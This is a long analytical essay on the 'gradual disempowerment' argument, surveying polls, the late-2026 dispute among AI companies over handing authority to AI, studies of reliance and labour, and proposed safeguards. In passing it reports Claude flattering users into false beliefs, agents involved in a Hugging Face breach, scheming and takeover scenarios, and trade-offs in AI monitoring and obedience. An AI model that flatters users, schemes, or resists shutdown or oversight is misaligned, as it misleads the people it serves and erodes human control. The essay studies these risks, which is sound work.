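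But refusing the crops cost Europe little. They made farming somewhat cheaper without transforming it, and Europe could still import modified soya to feed its animals. European shoppers also had leverage because supermarkets wanted their money. Refusing AI could cost much more. If a country's economy grew 2% a year and an equally large rival's grew 10%, the first would be less than half the size of the second after ten years. Jedlička is probably right to expect resistance, but people would have to start it while they still had leverage and be willing to accept the economic cost.

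### What people object to so far

Many people already object to the pace of AI. Hendrix (2026) compares five national polls in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

| Pollster | Month in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov | September | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% |
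| Quinnipiac | September | Companies should slow down or stop until someone can evaluate safety | 77% |
| AP-NORC | September | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| The Economist/YouGov | October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

CBS and Quinnipiac polled about a week apart, and differences in wording probably explain much of the gap between their results. A pause is easier to support when the question gives a reason for it and an end point.

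The objections have not yet slowed AI down. When industry leaders called for a slower pace in September, President Trump refused on competitiveness grounds, citing the race with China and saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

People may also object for reasons that have little to do with losing influence. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. A government could satisfy many of these people by making electricity cheaper.

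A more relevant survey, by Blue Rose Research, polled roughly 2,000 Americans on futures that AI companies present as success. Ruxandra Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 65% opposed a world without work, 72% opposed legal rights for AI, and 58% said they would press a button to stop AI from advancing. Teslo thinks most people sense that these futures would take away the leverage they get from their work and their place in institutions, even if they have never heard of gradual disempowerment.

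But the respondents were judging an end state, and gradual disempowerment would happen through a series of conveniences. Someone who wants humans to make every major decision may still let AI do their taxes, follow its medical advice and vote for a mayor who uses it to cut costs. They might not notice what they had given up. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, describes choosing which stories to read online without knowing why those stories had appeared. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5, 10 or 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They would then struggle to say what they objected to.

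### People who would approve

People would not resist handing their decisions to AI if they welcomed the change. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson criticises the 2025 paper for treating this handoff as bad in itself. He describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks aligned AI could do better on every count. Leaving the big decisions to humans might then be like leaving them to a ten-year-old, and refusing to hand over control "could be a grave mistake". He also thinks a handoff could increase people's effective control by helping them deal better with complex problems. But he wants strong evidence of deep alignment first, and suspects that it may not be enough for an AI not to seek power.

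One of the paper's authors replied that the most worrying development would be if the prevailing view became that people should give AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. Davidson agreed that ordinary competition would push culture in this direction, even if people kept their wealth. In his account, people who distrust AI use it less and start fewer AI companies, so they fall behind those who have convinced themselves to hand decisions over to it.

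Davidson doubted that culture would change so radically, because such changes often happen as an older generation dies, and he expects people to live much longer. Someone in the same discussion replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, when they stop working and fall out of touch. The paper predicts that almost everyone will lose influence in much the same way.

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thinks the selection is already happening. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes roon's claim that embracing AI has been the best predictor of an organisation's success in recent decades, and that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original goals. This is one insider's impression, and it leaves out companies that embraced AI and failed.

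If belief in handoff spreads because it helps people compete, its popularity is weak evidence that it is true. One participant in the discussion of Davidson's post was more hopeful, and thought that in an open contest of ideas, AI writers might persuade people to give up power only if giving it up was right. That would require good arguments to spread better than profitable ones.

### The dispute of November 2026

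In late November 2026, AI companies began to quarrel publicly over these questions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view often point to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive far less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

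Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as designing a cancer drug. He also said companies may need to slow or stop some uses of AI, including letting systems develop their successors without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed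 his earlier remarks.

Executives at rival companies had already spoken up for human control. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans "without actually doing anything different in their products". Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insisted that companies must keep building smarter AI.

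Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought Amodei's writing supported the original report and that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements and considered Axios's framing uncharitable, since anyone who uses a coding agent already leaves some decisions to AI. Amodei may sincerely oppose a handoff that some of his employees expect or want. Everyone involved also had commercial reasons to sound reassuring, including Anthropic, which had gone public the week before.

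Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is clear at the extremes, but gradual disempowerment happens in the cases between them. A ministry might let AI draft its budget, then assess benefit claims, then advise the minister on which claims to challenge. Each of these is a task, and nobody votes to let AI govern, yet the minister may end up approving decisions that AI has shaped at every stage.

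Some insiders seem more resigned than enthusiastic. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), someone who builds AI at a large company says that permanent rule by a benevolent AI is not his preferred outcome, but that he sees no other option once superintelligence exists. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described the same attitude in an October lecture, later published as *The Silent Consensus*. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that the industry shares this view because people think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. The alignment researcher Jan Leike rejects Ball's description.

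Such resignation is a problem for Jedlička. In his example of the bank run, a belief comes true because people act on it. If the people best able to change course believe they can't, they won't try, and their belief may come true in the same way. Mowshowitz adds a reason for their pessimism. Apart from not building superintelligent AI, he knows of no plan for keeping people in charge that is both stable and better than handoff.

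### Whether handoff would be a loss

How strongly people resist a handoff does not show whether it is wrong, because they might fight one that would have been good for them or welcome one that harms them. Davidson judges handoff mainly by its results. If aligned AI would cure diseases and prevent wars that human leaders would not, then more people would die if humans stayed in charge.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, takes a similar view. Teslo quotes his suggestion that once people were sure a godlike AI was fully aligned, they could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was fully aligned, and at what point most of humanity would get to consent.

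An essay from the research group Forethought focuses more on which kind of AI takes over. It argues for AI that thinks carefully about ethics and acts on its conclusions, because otherwise the moral mistakes of 21st-century people might become permanent. Such an AI could depart far from what people now want. The essay notes that readers can prefer this kind of AI to others and still think any handoff would be bad.

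Others think people lose something when they stop governing themselves, even if they become healthier and richer. Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, and said that faster or more efficient decisions would not justify giving up self-determination.

Davidson's argument is much stronger for a handoff that people can reverse. Suppose they are 95% sure that an AI is aligned. If they let it run the hospitals for a trial period and can take them back, a mistake would be harmful, but they could probably correct it. If they give it permanent control of everything, they accept a 5% chance of a mistake they can never correct. Waiting can also do harm, since patients may die whom the AI would have saved, but people can later decide to stop waiting.

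Consent is harder to resolve. In the Blue Rose survey, 59% of Americans rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Someone who judges handoff only by its results could think they are mistaken and try to persuade them, while a person who values self-government would see their refusal as reason enough not to go ahead.

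## What has been measured so far

Kulveit and colleagues gave no probability or date for gradual disempowerment, but they listed things researchers could measure to see whether it was happening. Nearly two years later, good data exist for only a few of them.

| What the 2025 paper proposed measuring | Closest data by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Official statistics, published regularly |
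| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and other capital | National accounts mostly fold AI into software and equipment |
| How many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much it spends unsupervised | Interviews and case studies at a few dozen companies |
| How much widely consumed content comes from AI | Occasional estimates for web articles and press releases |
| How common and deep people's relationships with AI are | Studies of chatbot conversations, mostly by AI companies |
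| How complex laws are, and what AI does in policymaking, courts and security forces | Individual cases |
| Whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes | General research on democracy, little of it about AI |

The best data are on things that governments or companies already had reasons to measure. Researchers have the least data on who makes large decisions and whether voters can still change policy, the questions most relevant to the gradual disempowerment argument.

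### Use, reliance and lost influence

A city planner uses AI if she drafts reports with it, and relies on it if she could no longer write a decent report without it. Neither means that anyone has lost influence. Residents would lose influence if they elected a council to stop new car parks, but the planning office kept approving them because nobody could get its AI systems to do anything else.

Gradual disempowerment is a prediction that people will lose influence, meaning that they will want a different outcome but no longer be able to bring it about. Use can lead to reliance, and reliance can lead to lost influence, but neither step is automatic. People have relied on electricity for a century and still regulate the companies that supply it. Kulveit and colleagues list distinguishing helpful uses of AI from harmful displacement as an open research question.

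### What happens in conversations with Claude

The largest study of individuals, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the 2025 paper.

They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a project that would clear a local forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is scrubland, or pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife when they otherwise wouldn't. It might also write them a public comment that doesn't express their view.

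A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the study mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Opus also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

| Type of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
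|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Action | A user hands over decisions across many parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare, with the most common type appearing in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, though, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations.

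In these cases, Claude agreed too eagerly with what users already believed more often than it invented falsehoods, which it seldom did. Users came back for more. Some had Claude script whole romantic exchanges, including how many hours to wait before replying, and a few later wrote that a message "wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. This supports the worry that people may not notice some kinds of harm. Companies also use people's preferences to decide which answers to reward in training. When Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that score answers during Claude's training, its scores did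 little to encourage or discourage disempowering replies.

Potential distortion also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in what users discussed cannot fully explain the increase. But the mix of people who left ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

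The exact rates are uncertain. Opus's ratings were within one severity level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Severe cases are rare, so even a small error rate could distort the results. If Opus wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The rates could also be too low, because the study examined each conversation in isolation and would have missed anyone who regretted following Claude's advice but never told Claude.

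The study gives good evidence of reliance, and some evidence that a few people lost control over their beliefs and actions. It does not measure influence over society. A prisoner can be empowered under its definition if he understands his situation and acts on his values, so people could score perfectly while having no say in how their country was run.

Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two might be connected. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If these teams win and their human members mostly pass on the AI's suggestions, important work could stop expressing human values even though people still appear to be doing it.

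### How much work AI can do

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI could replace freelancers who work online. It uses projects that clients had paid professionals to do, such as product animations, architectural plans and data analysis. Each AI agent gets the freelancer's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

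The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is a very fast increase on economically valuable work. It makes one of the argument's premises, that AI will become a competitive substitute for much human labour, considerably more plausible than when the paper came out.

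But the index measures what AI can do, which doesn't even show whether people use it. It leaves out work that requires being there in person or regular contact with the client. A company may also keep a designer whose work AI can match, because she knows what its customers complained about last year.

Anthropic's *Economic Index* reports that the share of Claude conversations in which users delegated a complete task rose from 27% to 39% during 2025. Companies that connect their own software to Claude delegate more. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that 77% of this business use followed a pattern of automation. The figure is a share of usage, not of companies, and people who build software around a model are usually trying to automate something.

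A later edition of the index drew on 2 million conversations. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) summarised it as finding that AI mostly helps people do their jobs. The two findings are compatible, since an accountant, for example, can delegate an entire spreadsheet and still decide what to tell the client.

### Jobs and labour's share of income

Labour's share of income is the closest official measure of how much the economy depends on workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% of output in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. It had been above 60% for most of the late twentieth century. This series covers less of the economy than the baseline Kulveit and colleagues used, which was roughly 60% of GDP.

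The long fall in workers' share is in the direction the argument predicts, but most of it came before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed cheaper machinery, foreign competition and the growing power of large companies, among other causes. The figure can't yet show how much AI has added to the fall.

AI's effect is easier to isolate in studies of particular jobs. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare jobs by how much of the work AI can do. They found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, and they later raised the estimate to 16%. Employment among older workers in the same jobs showed no such decline.

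The timing of the decline raises doubts about whether AI caused it. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring for exposed entry-level jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Nearly half of the 16% decline had happened by June 2023. Frank and his colleagues think those early losses are more likely to have come from rising interest rates and cuts at large technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, than from automation. AI could still explain some of the later decline.

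Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, linking surveys to official records of pay and hours. Many of the workers used chatbots, often with their employer's encouragement, but the study found no effect on their earnings or hours through 2024. Its estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small average effects. These workers had weaker tools than the agents of 2026, so the result is more useful as a baseline than as a forecast.

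More recent evidence also points to slower hiring and few job losses. Anthropic ranked occupations' exposure to AI by how much of their work people were doing with Claude. City AM's *Anthropic: AI hasn't caused job losses yet, but hiring is slowing* reports that the study found little evidence of higher unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but some signs that fewer young people were entering them. The economist Storm, a fierce critic of the AI industry, cites a survey of 6,000 firms in four countries in which about 80% reported no measurable effect from AI on employment or productivity over three years.

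In another analysis by Anthropic, people in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI mentioned a threat to their work three times as often as people in the least exposed quarter.

Interviews can explain how employment might change without layoffs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the companies hiring less expected to grow without adding staff they would once have needed. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned.

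Neely points out that a hiring freeze needs no announcement and gives nobody a reason to object. A worker who loses her job can complain to her union or her member of parliament, but someone who was never hired may not know that the job would have existed. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that contractors, especially those abroad, were the first to lose work. Contractors have little influence over the company, and those abroad have none over its government.

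One company did without junior analysts because its executives could use AI to query its databases themselves. But junior analysts learn which results to distrust by writing and defending such queries. Kulveit and colleagues predicted that employers would stop investing in human skills once they expected AI to replace them, and this looks like a small example.

All of the companies were Anthropic's customers, and the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the economy, so the interviews are better evidence of how reduced hiring happens than of how common it is. Together with the payroll studies, they suggest that some employers have begun to need fewer new workers. That would weaken one source of people's influence, though the data don't show that the remaining workers have less say over pay or company policy.

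### Who decides inside companies

In *Humans in the Loop*, an April 2026 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Armstrong and Shah looked more closely at what people do once their employer adopts AI. They studied more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing, and interviewed managers, workers and the people building the tools. Google's Digital Future Initiative helped pay for the work.

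Researchers found that people were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. Doctors check notes that AI writes from recordings of appointments, and lawyers review clauses it picks out. Supervisory jobs vary widely in quality. Supervising a nuclear plant is well paid and interesting, while watching a factory machine often pays badly.

Armstrong and Shah found no significant layoffs linked to AI and no consistent change in the skills jobs required. They noticed slower hiring of junior software engineers, but could not tell whether AI had reduced the need for them or companies merely expected it to. Job postings in customer service had also begun to fall a year before ChatGPT was released.

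Companies differed widely in how much they delegated to AI. One used a language model to sort customers' questions but not to answer them, because it couldn't predict what the model would write. Instead, a simpler program sent a fixed reply to each type of question. The company therefore used AI heavily while keeping control of what it told its customers.

This variety is mild evidence against the idea that competition forces all employers to act alike. But Armstrong and Shah mostly studied large, established companies during the first three years of a new technology. They note that the bigger change might come from new companies that organise work completely differently. Cautious employers would also face competitive pressure from such companies.

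They also considered AI agents a small step beyond earlier office automation. That judgement already looks dated for the companies furthest ahead. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

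Anthropic's employees build tools to summarise and monitor the work of the company's AI agents. This is strong evidence that they rely on the agents, and it shows why having a person in charge may mean less over time. But employees still set the goals, and the company can change what its agents do. Anthropic is also an unusual employer because it makes the agents.

*The autonomy paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026), written by a technology executive, describes a less visible shift, in which a recruiter still makes the final decision but never sees the applicants AI left off the shortlist. The article gives examples but no measurements of how often this happens. It cites figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) showing that 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% two years earlier, but the figures cover any use of AI, from selecting staff to editing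 emails.

EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports on a paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi that describes two ways supervision could become ineffective. People who approve an agent's actions all day may stop paying attention, and people who no longer do the work may lose the skill to judge it. Experience with older automation, such as autopilots, makes both plausible, but the MIT study did not measure either.

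### AI in what people read and say

Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford estimated that by late 2024, language models had written or substantially altered about 24% of the text in corporate press releases, 18% in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator and 14% in United Nations press releases. They compared word frequencies across whole collections of documents. This method is more reliable than judging whether AI wrote a single document, but it misses AI-generated text that people have edited heavily.

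Estimates for the web are higher. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite used a detection program on a sample of 65,000 English-language articles and classed about half of the newest ones as AI-written. It also found that people had written most of the articles that ranked well in Google search. Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking widely consumed content, and by that measure AI's share was much smaller than its share of new articles.

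There is also evidence that AI changes how people talk. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studied transcripts of hundreds of thousands of academic talks and podcasts. After ChatGPT's release, speakers used words especially common in its output, such as "delve" and "meticulous", noticeably more than they would have if earlier trends had continued. Some speakers may have read from scripts written with AI, but the pattern also appeared in conversational podcasts.

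The spread of "delve" from AI to people is a case of the cultural transmission that the argument about culture requires, but the change is harmless. Lost influence would mean that AI changed people's beliefs or values in ways they would reject if they understood what had happened, and vocabulary is poor evidence of that. A better study would follow people's political or moral views for years and compare those who get most of their reading from AI with those who don't.

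### AI in government and the courts

In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law that ChatGPT had written. It stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, did not tell his colleagues where the text had come from until after the vote.

The councillors didn't know who had drafted the law, but they could read and repeal it, and Rosário had chosen its purpose. The case shows how easily AI can enter lawmaking unnoticed, but it is weak evidence of lost influence. The United Arab Emirates went further in 2025, announcing a system that would draft laws, track their effects and suggest amendments. But the announcement shows only what the government intends, and citizens there already had little control over legislation.

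In 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings with serious errors, including made-up quotations. They later told the Senate that staff members had used AI and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Lawyers in the cases had spotted the mistakes, and both judges tightened their rules. People noticed and corrected their overreliance on AI here, but the errors might have survived if the lawyers on both sides and the judges' clerks had all depended on similar AI systems.

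The clearest example of lost influence in public administration is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and involved no advanced AI. It used a crude automated calculation to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare. Many did not owe the money but had to prove it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government ended the scheme after legal challenges, repaid the money and faced a royal commission.

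Robodebt shows that automation can take influence away from people who depend on the state, long before machines can replace its officials. It also shows that courts, journalists and campaigners could restore that influence. Kulveit and colleagues predict what happens when such remedies stop working, and none of these cases is close to that point.

### What would count against the argument

A fair test of the gradual disempowerment argument needs situations in which its proponents and critics predict different outcomes. Widespread use of AI would not confirm the argument. Prosperity would not refute it either, because Kulveit and colleagues expect relative disempowerment to look like prosperity.

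Wages offer one such test, but only once automation has gone far enough. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise for years before they collapse, so healthy wages in 2026 are consistent with both sides of the argument. If AI could do nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and later most physical work, while labour's share of income held steady for a decade, that would be strong evidence against the economic part of the argument. A falling share would support the claim that employers need people less, though people might still keep their influence as owners and voters.

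Researchers could test whether supervision still works inside organisations by planting errors for people to catch. For example, a benefits office could secretly add 100 wrong recommendations to its AI system's output each year. Counting how often officials overrule the AI isn't enough, since they may do so less often simply because it has improved. If officials catch 80 of the planted errors in the first year and 30 in the fifth, they are losing the ability to supervise. If they still catch 80 after five years of heavier use, people can evidently delegate a great deal and stay in control.

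Competition needs a separate test, since the argument relies on it to explain why people won't stop delegating. Researchers could follow similar companies that delegate different amounts. If those that kept people in charge of important decisions survived and grew about as well as their rivals, the competitive pressure to delegate would be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues think. The variety that Armstrong and Shah found makes this comparison possible.

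For states, the most direct measure is whether policy still changes when public opinion does. Political scientists already estimate this by comparing surveys with later laws. If governments that came to rely heavily on AI for revenue and administration stayed as responsive as before, that would count strongly against the argument, much as Norway's stable democracy limits what anyone can conclude from oil states. If responsiveness fell first and furthest where governments had delegated most, that would be the first direct evidence for the argument. Researchers would need to measure responsiveness now, before nearly every government has delegated much of its work, to have a baseline for later results.

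## What the critique would add to safety planning

Better measurement is one of four responses that Kulveit and colleagues propose. They also want to limit how much influence AI acquires, strengthen people's influence, and learn how to align whole systems of people and AI. They think a robust response needs progress on all four, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

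### Measuring human influence

Measurement would give people early warning, while they can still act. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track indicators such as labour's share of income, and to test whether models can move people emotionally, write persuasive prose or invent ideologies. Most existing tests cover science and mathematics. They also want researchers to study how trouble in one system spreads to another, for example by measuring how much lobbying AI does, because lobbying turns money into political power.

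Nobody knows what a healthy level of human influence over an economy would be, and Kulveit and colleagues list the location of any tipping points as an open question. Companies could also game the figures by having an employee sign every decision an AI makes. Measuring the loss of influence also wouldn't stop it. If a government announced that AI made 60% of large investment decisions, companies would still have just as much reason to hand over more of them.

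### Limiting AI's influence

Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's autonomy in certain fields, and stop AI systems from owning assets or trading in some markets. They could also tax AI revenue progressively and use some of the money to subsidise human work in key sectors. Such rules protect people's leverage directly. For example, a hospital would still need doctors if the law required doctors to make its diagnoses.

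Kulveit and colleagues concede that these limits often sacrifice something valuable, and that the more they sacrifice, the more companies gain by evading them. Suppose an oversight rule costs a bank $1 million a year and the regulator catches one breach in ten. Obeying is cheaper only if the fine exceeds $10 million. If AI improves until the rule costs the bank $50 million a year, the fine has to exceed $500 million.

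Countries face the same temptation. If some give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. The limits would therefore depend on international coordination, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to serve "mostly as stopgaps". A stopgap can still be worth having. For example, requiring humans to make medical diagnoses for ten more years would keep medical schools open during that time, so a country that later changed its mind would still have doctors.

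### Strengthening people's influence

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest making people better at steering institutions. Their ideas include faster and more representative democratic processes, AI whose outputs people can understand, and better forecasting.

"Gradual Disempowerment" mentions conditional prediction markets as a forecasting tool. In these markets, traders bet on what will happen if a government adopts a policy. One market might forecast household income in 2035 if parliament passes an AI tax, and another might forecast it if parliament rejects the tax. Once parliament has decided, the organisers refund the bets in the market whose condition was not met. The gap between the two forecasts gives voters a rough idea of the tax's effect in advance, but it can mislead them. If parliament would pass the tax only in a recession, the tax will look harmful even if it helps.

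The most ambitious idea is the AI delegate, which would represent one person faithfully and work fast enough to keep up with other AI systems. A tenant's delegate could read a 900-page redevelopment plan and file an objection overnight. This would help offset the disadvantage people face because they make decisions slowly.

But the landlord may have a better delegate. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people represented by the weaker model got worse deals and didn't notice. It is also unclear whether delegates would cooperate well enough to solve problems their users share. Even an excellent delegate can only argue the tenant's case, and a council that no longer needs the tenant's work or taxes can ignore it. Delegates would strengthen explicit control, but that control depends partly on the implicit alignment that AI is expected to weaken.

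### Aligning whole systems

Kulveit and colleagues' broadest proposal is "ecosystem alignment", research into keeping human values and agency intact in systems where many people, institutions and AI systems interact. Alignment research has mostly dealt with individual AI systems, and institutional design has dealt with human participants.

Suppose a hospital's AI describes treatments in whatever way earns the most money, and an insurer's AI looks for grounds to refuse the hospital's claims. Both do what their owners want, but patients wait longer and pay more. Retraining either AI to follow its owner more closely would make this worse. Aligning the whole system might mean changing the payment rules, the appeals process and the AI together, so that the hospital and the insurer do best when patients recover.

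This response best fits the diagnosis and is also the least developed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest borrowing from systems ecology, institutional economics and complexity science, but they do not offer a design. Without a clear picture of a good society with highly capable AI, researchers can't say what they would be designing for.

### Where plans against takeover would also help

Slower deployment would give evaluators more time to find dangerous behaviour and give schools, unions and legislatures more time to adapt. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) draw on the Hugging Face breach and their own work in education to argue, in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, that competition is pushing AI into use faster than people can control it. This is a reason to slow down whether one worries more about takeover or gradual disempowerment.

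However, a company can delay a model's release without delaying its development. If it holds a model back for a year but uses it internally, the public gains time while the company extends its lead. The model could also do harm inside the company, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. A halt of the kind MIRI wants would avoid both problems, but the AI already in use might still replace many workers.

AI that tells its users the truth would help too. A model that is honest about its aims can't scheme, and Greenblatt's argument requires a model that warns its user about a bad deal. But developers would need different tests for these two kinds of honesty, because a model could have no hidden aims and still flatter its user into a terrible decision.

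Planning for takeover and planning for gradual disempowerment both need outside scrutiny, though of different things. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, objects that the European Union's AI Act evaluates individual models, much as regulators before the financial crisis examined individual banks and overlooked the system they formed. Liability law has a similar gap, because it depends on identifying someone whose action caused a harm, and thousands of small interactions may have caused it together. Fortunato's main example is the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face breach. People worried about takeover therefore have their own reasons to look beyond single models.

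Concerns about gradual disempowerment and AI takeover overlap most inside AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) comes from Apollo Research, which is known for testing models for scheming. It uses "handoff" to mean a company delegating all its AI research and development to its own agents, including safety assessments and release decisions. Agents begin by assisting staff. As the agents multiply and improve, the tasks people still do become bottlenecks, and competition pushes companies to delegate those as well. Pistillo and colleagues treat handoff as a national security threat and a major cause of loss of control, but the process they describe is gradual and can start without a scheming AI. A law that kept release decisions with people would address both dangers.

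### Where the two pull apart

Some measures that reduce one danger would increase the other.

| Measure | Effect on the risk of takeover | Effect on people's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced AI in a few supervised laboratories | Fewer places where a dangerous system could escape | A few people control access to the best AI |
| Spread advanced AI widely | More chances of an accident and fewer ways to stop one | Less concentrated power, but employers can replace staff sooner |
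| Train AI always to obey its operator | AI is less likely to pursue its own aims | Governments no longer depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse |
| Use AI to monitor AI | Monitors catch more bad behaviour | People rely on AI to tell them what AI is doing |
| Stop AI from owning assets | A misaligned system has less money, but also fewer lawful ways to get what it wants | Wealth stays legally in human hands |

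The choice between concentrating AI and spreading it is the hardest of these. Suppose each organisation that runs an advanced system has an independent 1% chance of losing control of it each year. The chance that at least one loses control in a given year is about 5% with five organisations and over 99% with 500. But with only five, a handful of executives and officials would decide who got to use the technology and on what terms.

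Spreading AI widely is a better remedy for power concentration than for gradual disempowerment. A small firm that runs its own model depends less on OpenAI, but it may still need fewer employees. A country could instead keep the most dangerous systems in a few places and share authority over them more widely, as many countries do with nuclear power stations. This would work only if the regulators stayed accountable to the public, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that states will always have a reason to allow that.

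Obedience creates a similar problem. Safety researchers worried about takeover want AI that does not resist its operators, but citizens have sometimes been safe from their own governments because soldiers refused to shoot. An AI that refused to fire on a crowd would preserve some of that protection, but it would also be a weapon that can overrule its commander. One compromise is an AI that may decline an order but never lies, sabotages anything or resists shutdown. A government could still retrain it to comply, so the protection would last only as long as someone outside the government had some control over the training.

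### How far institutions have taken it up

Researchers have taken up the idea more readily than governments or companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Kulveit and colleagues and counts gradual growth in AI's economic, cultural and governmental influence as one route to loss of control. It recommends studying how this happens and discussing how people can keep meaningful control of institutions.

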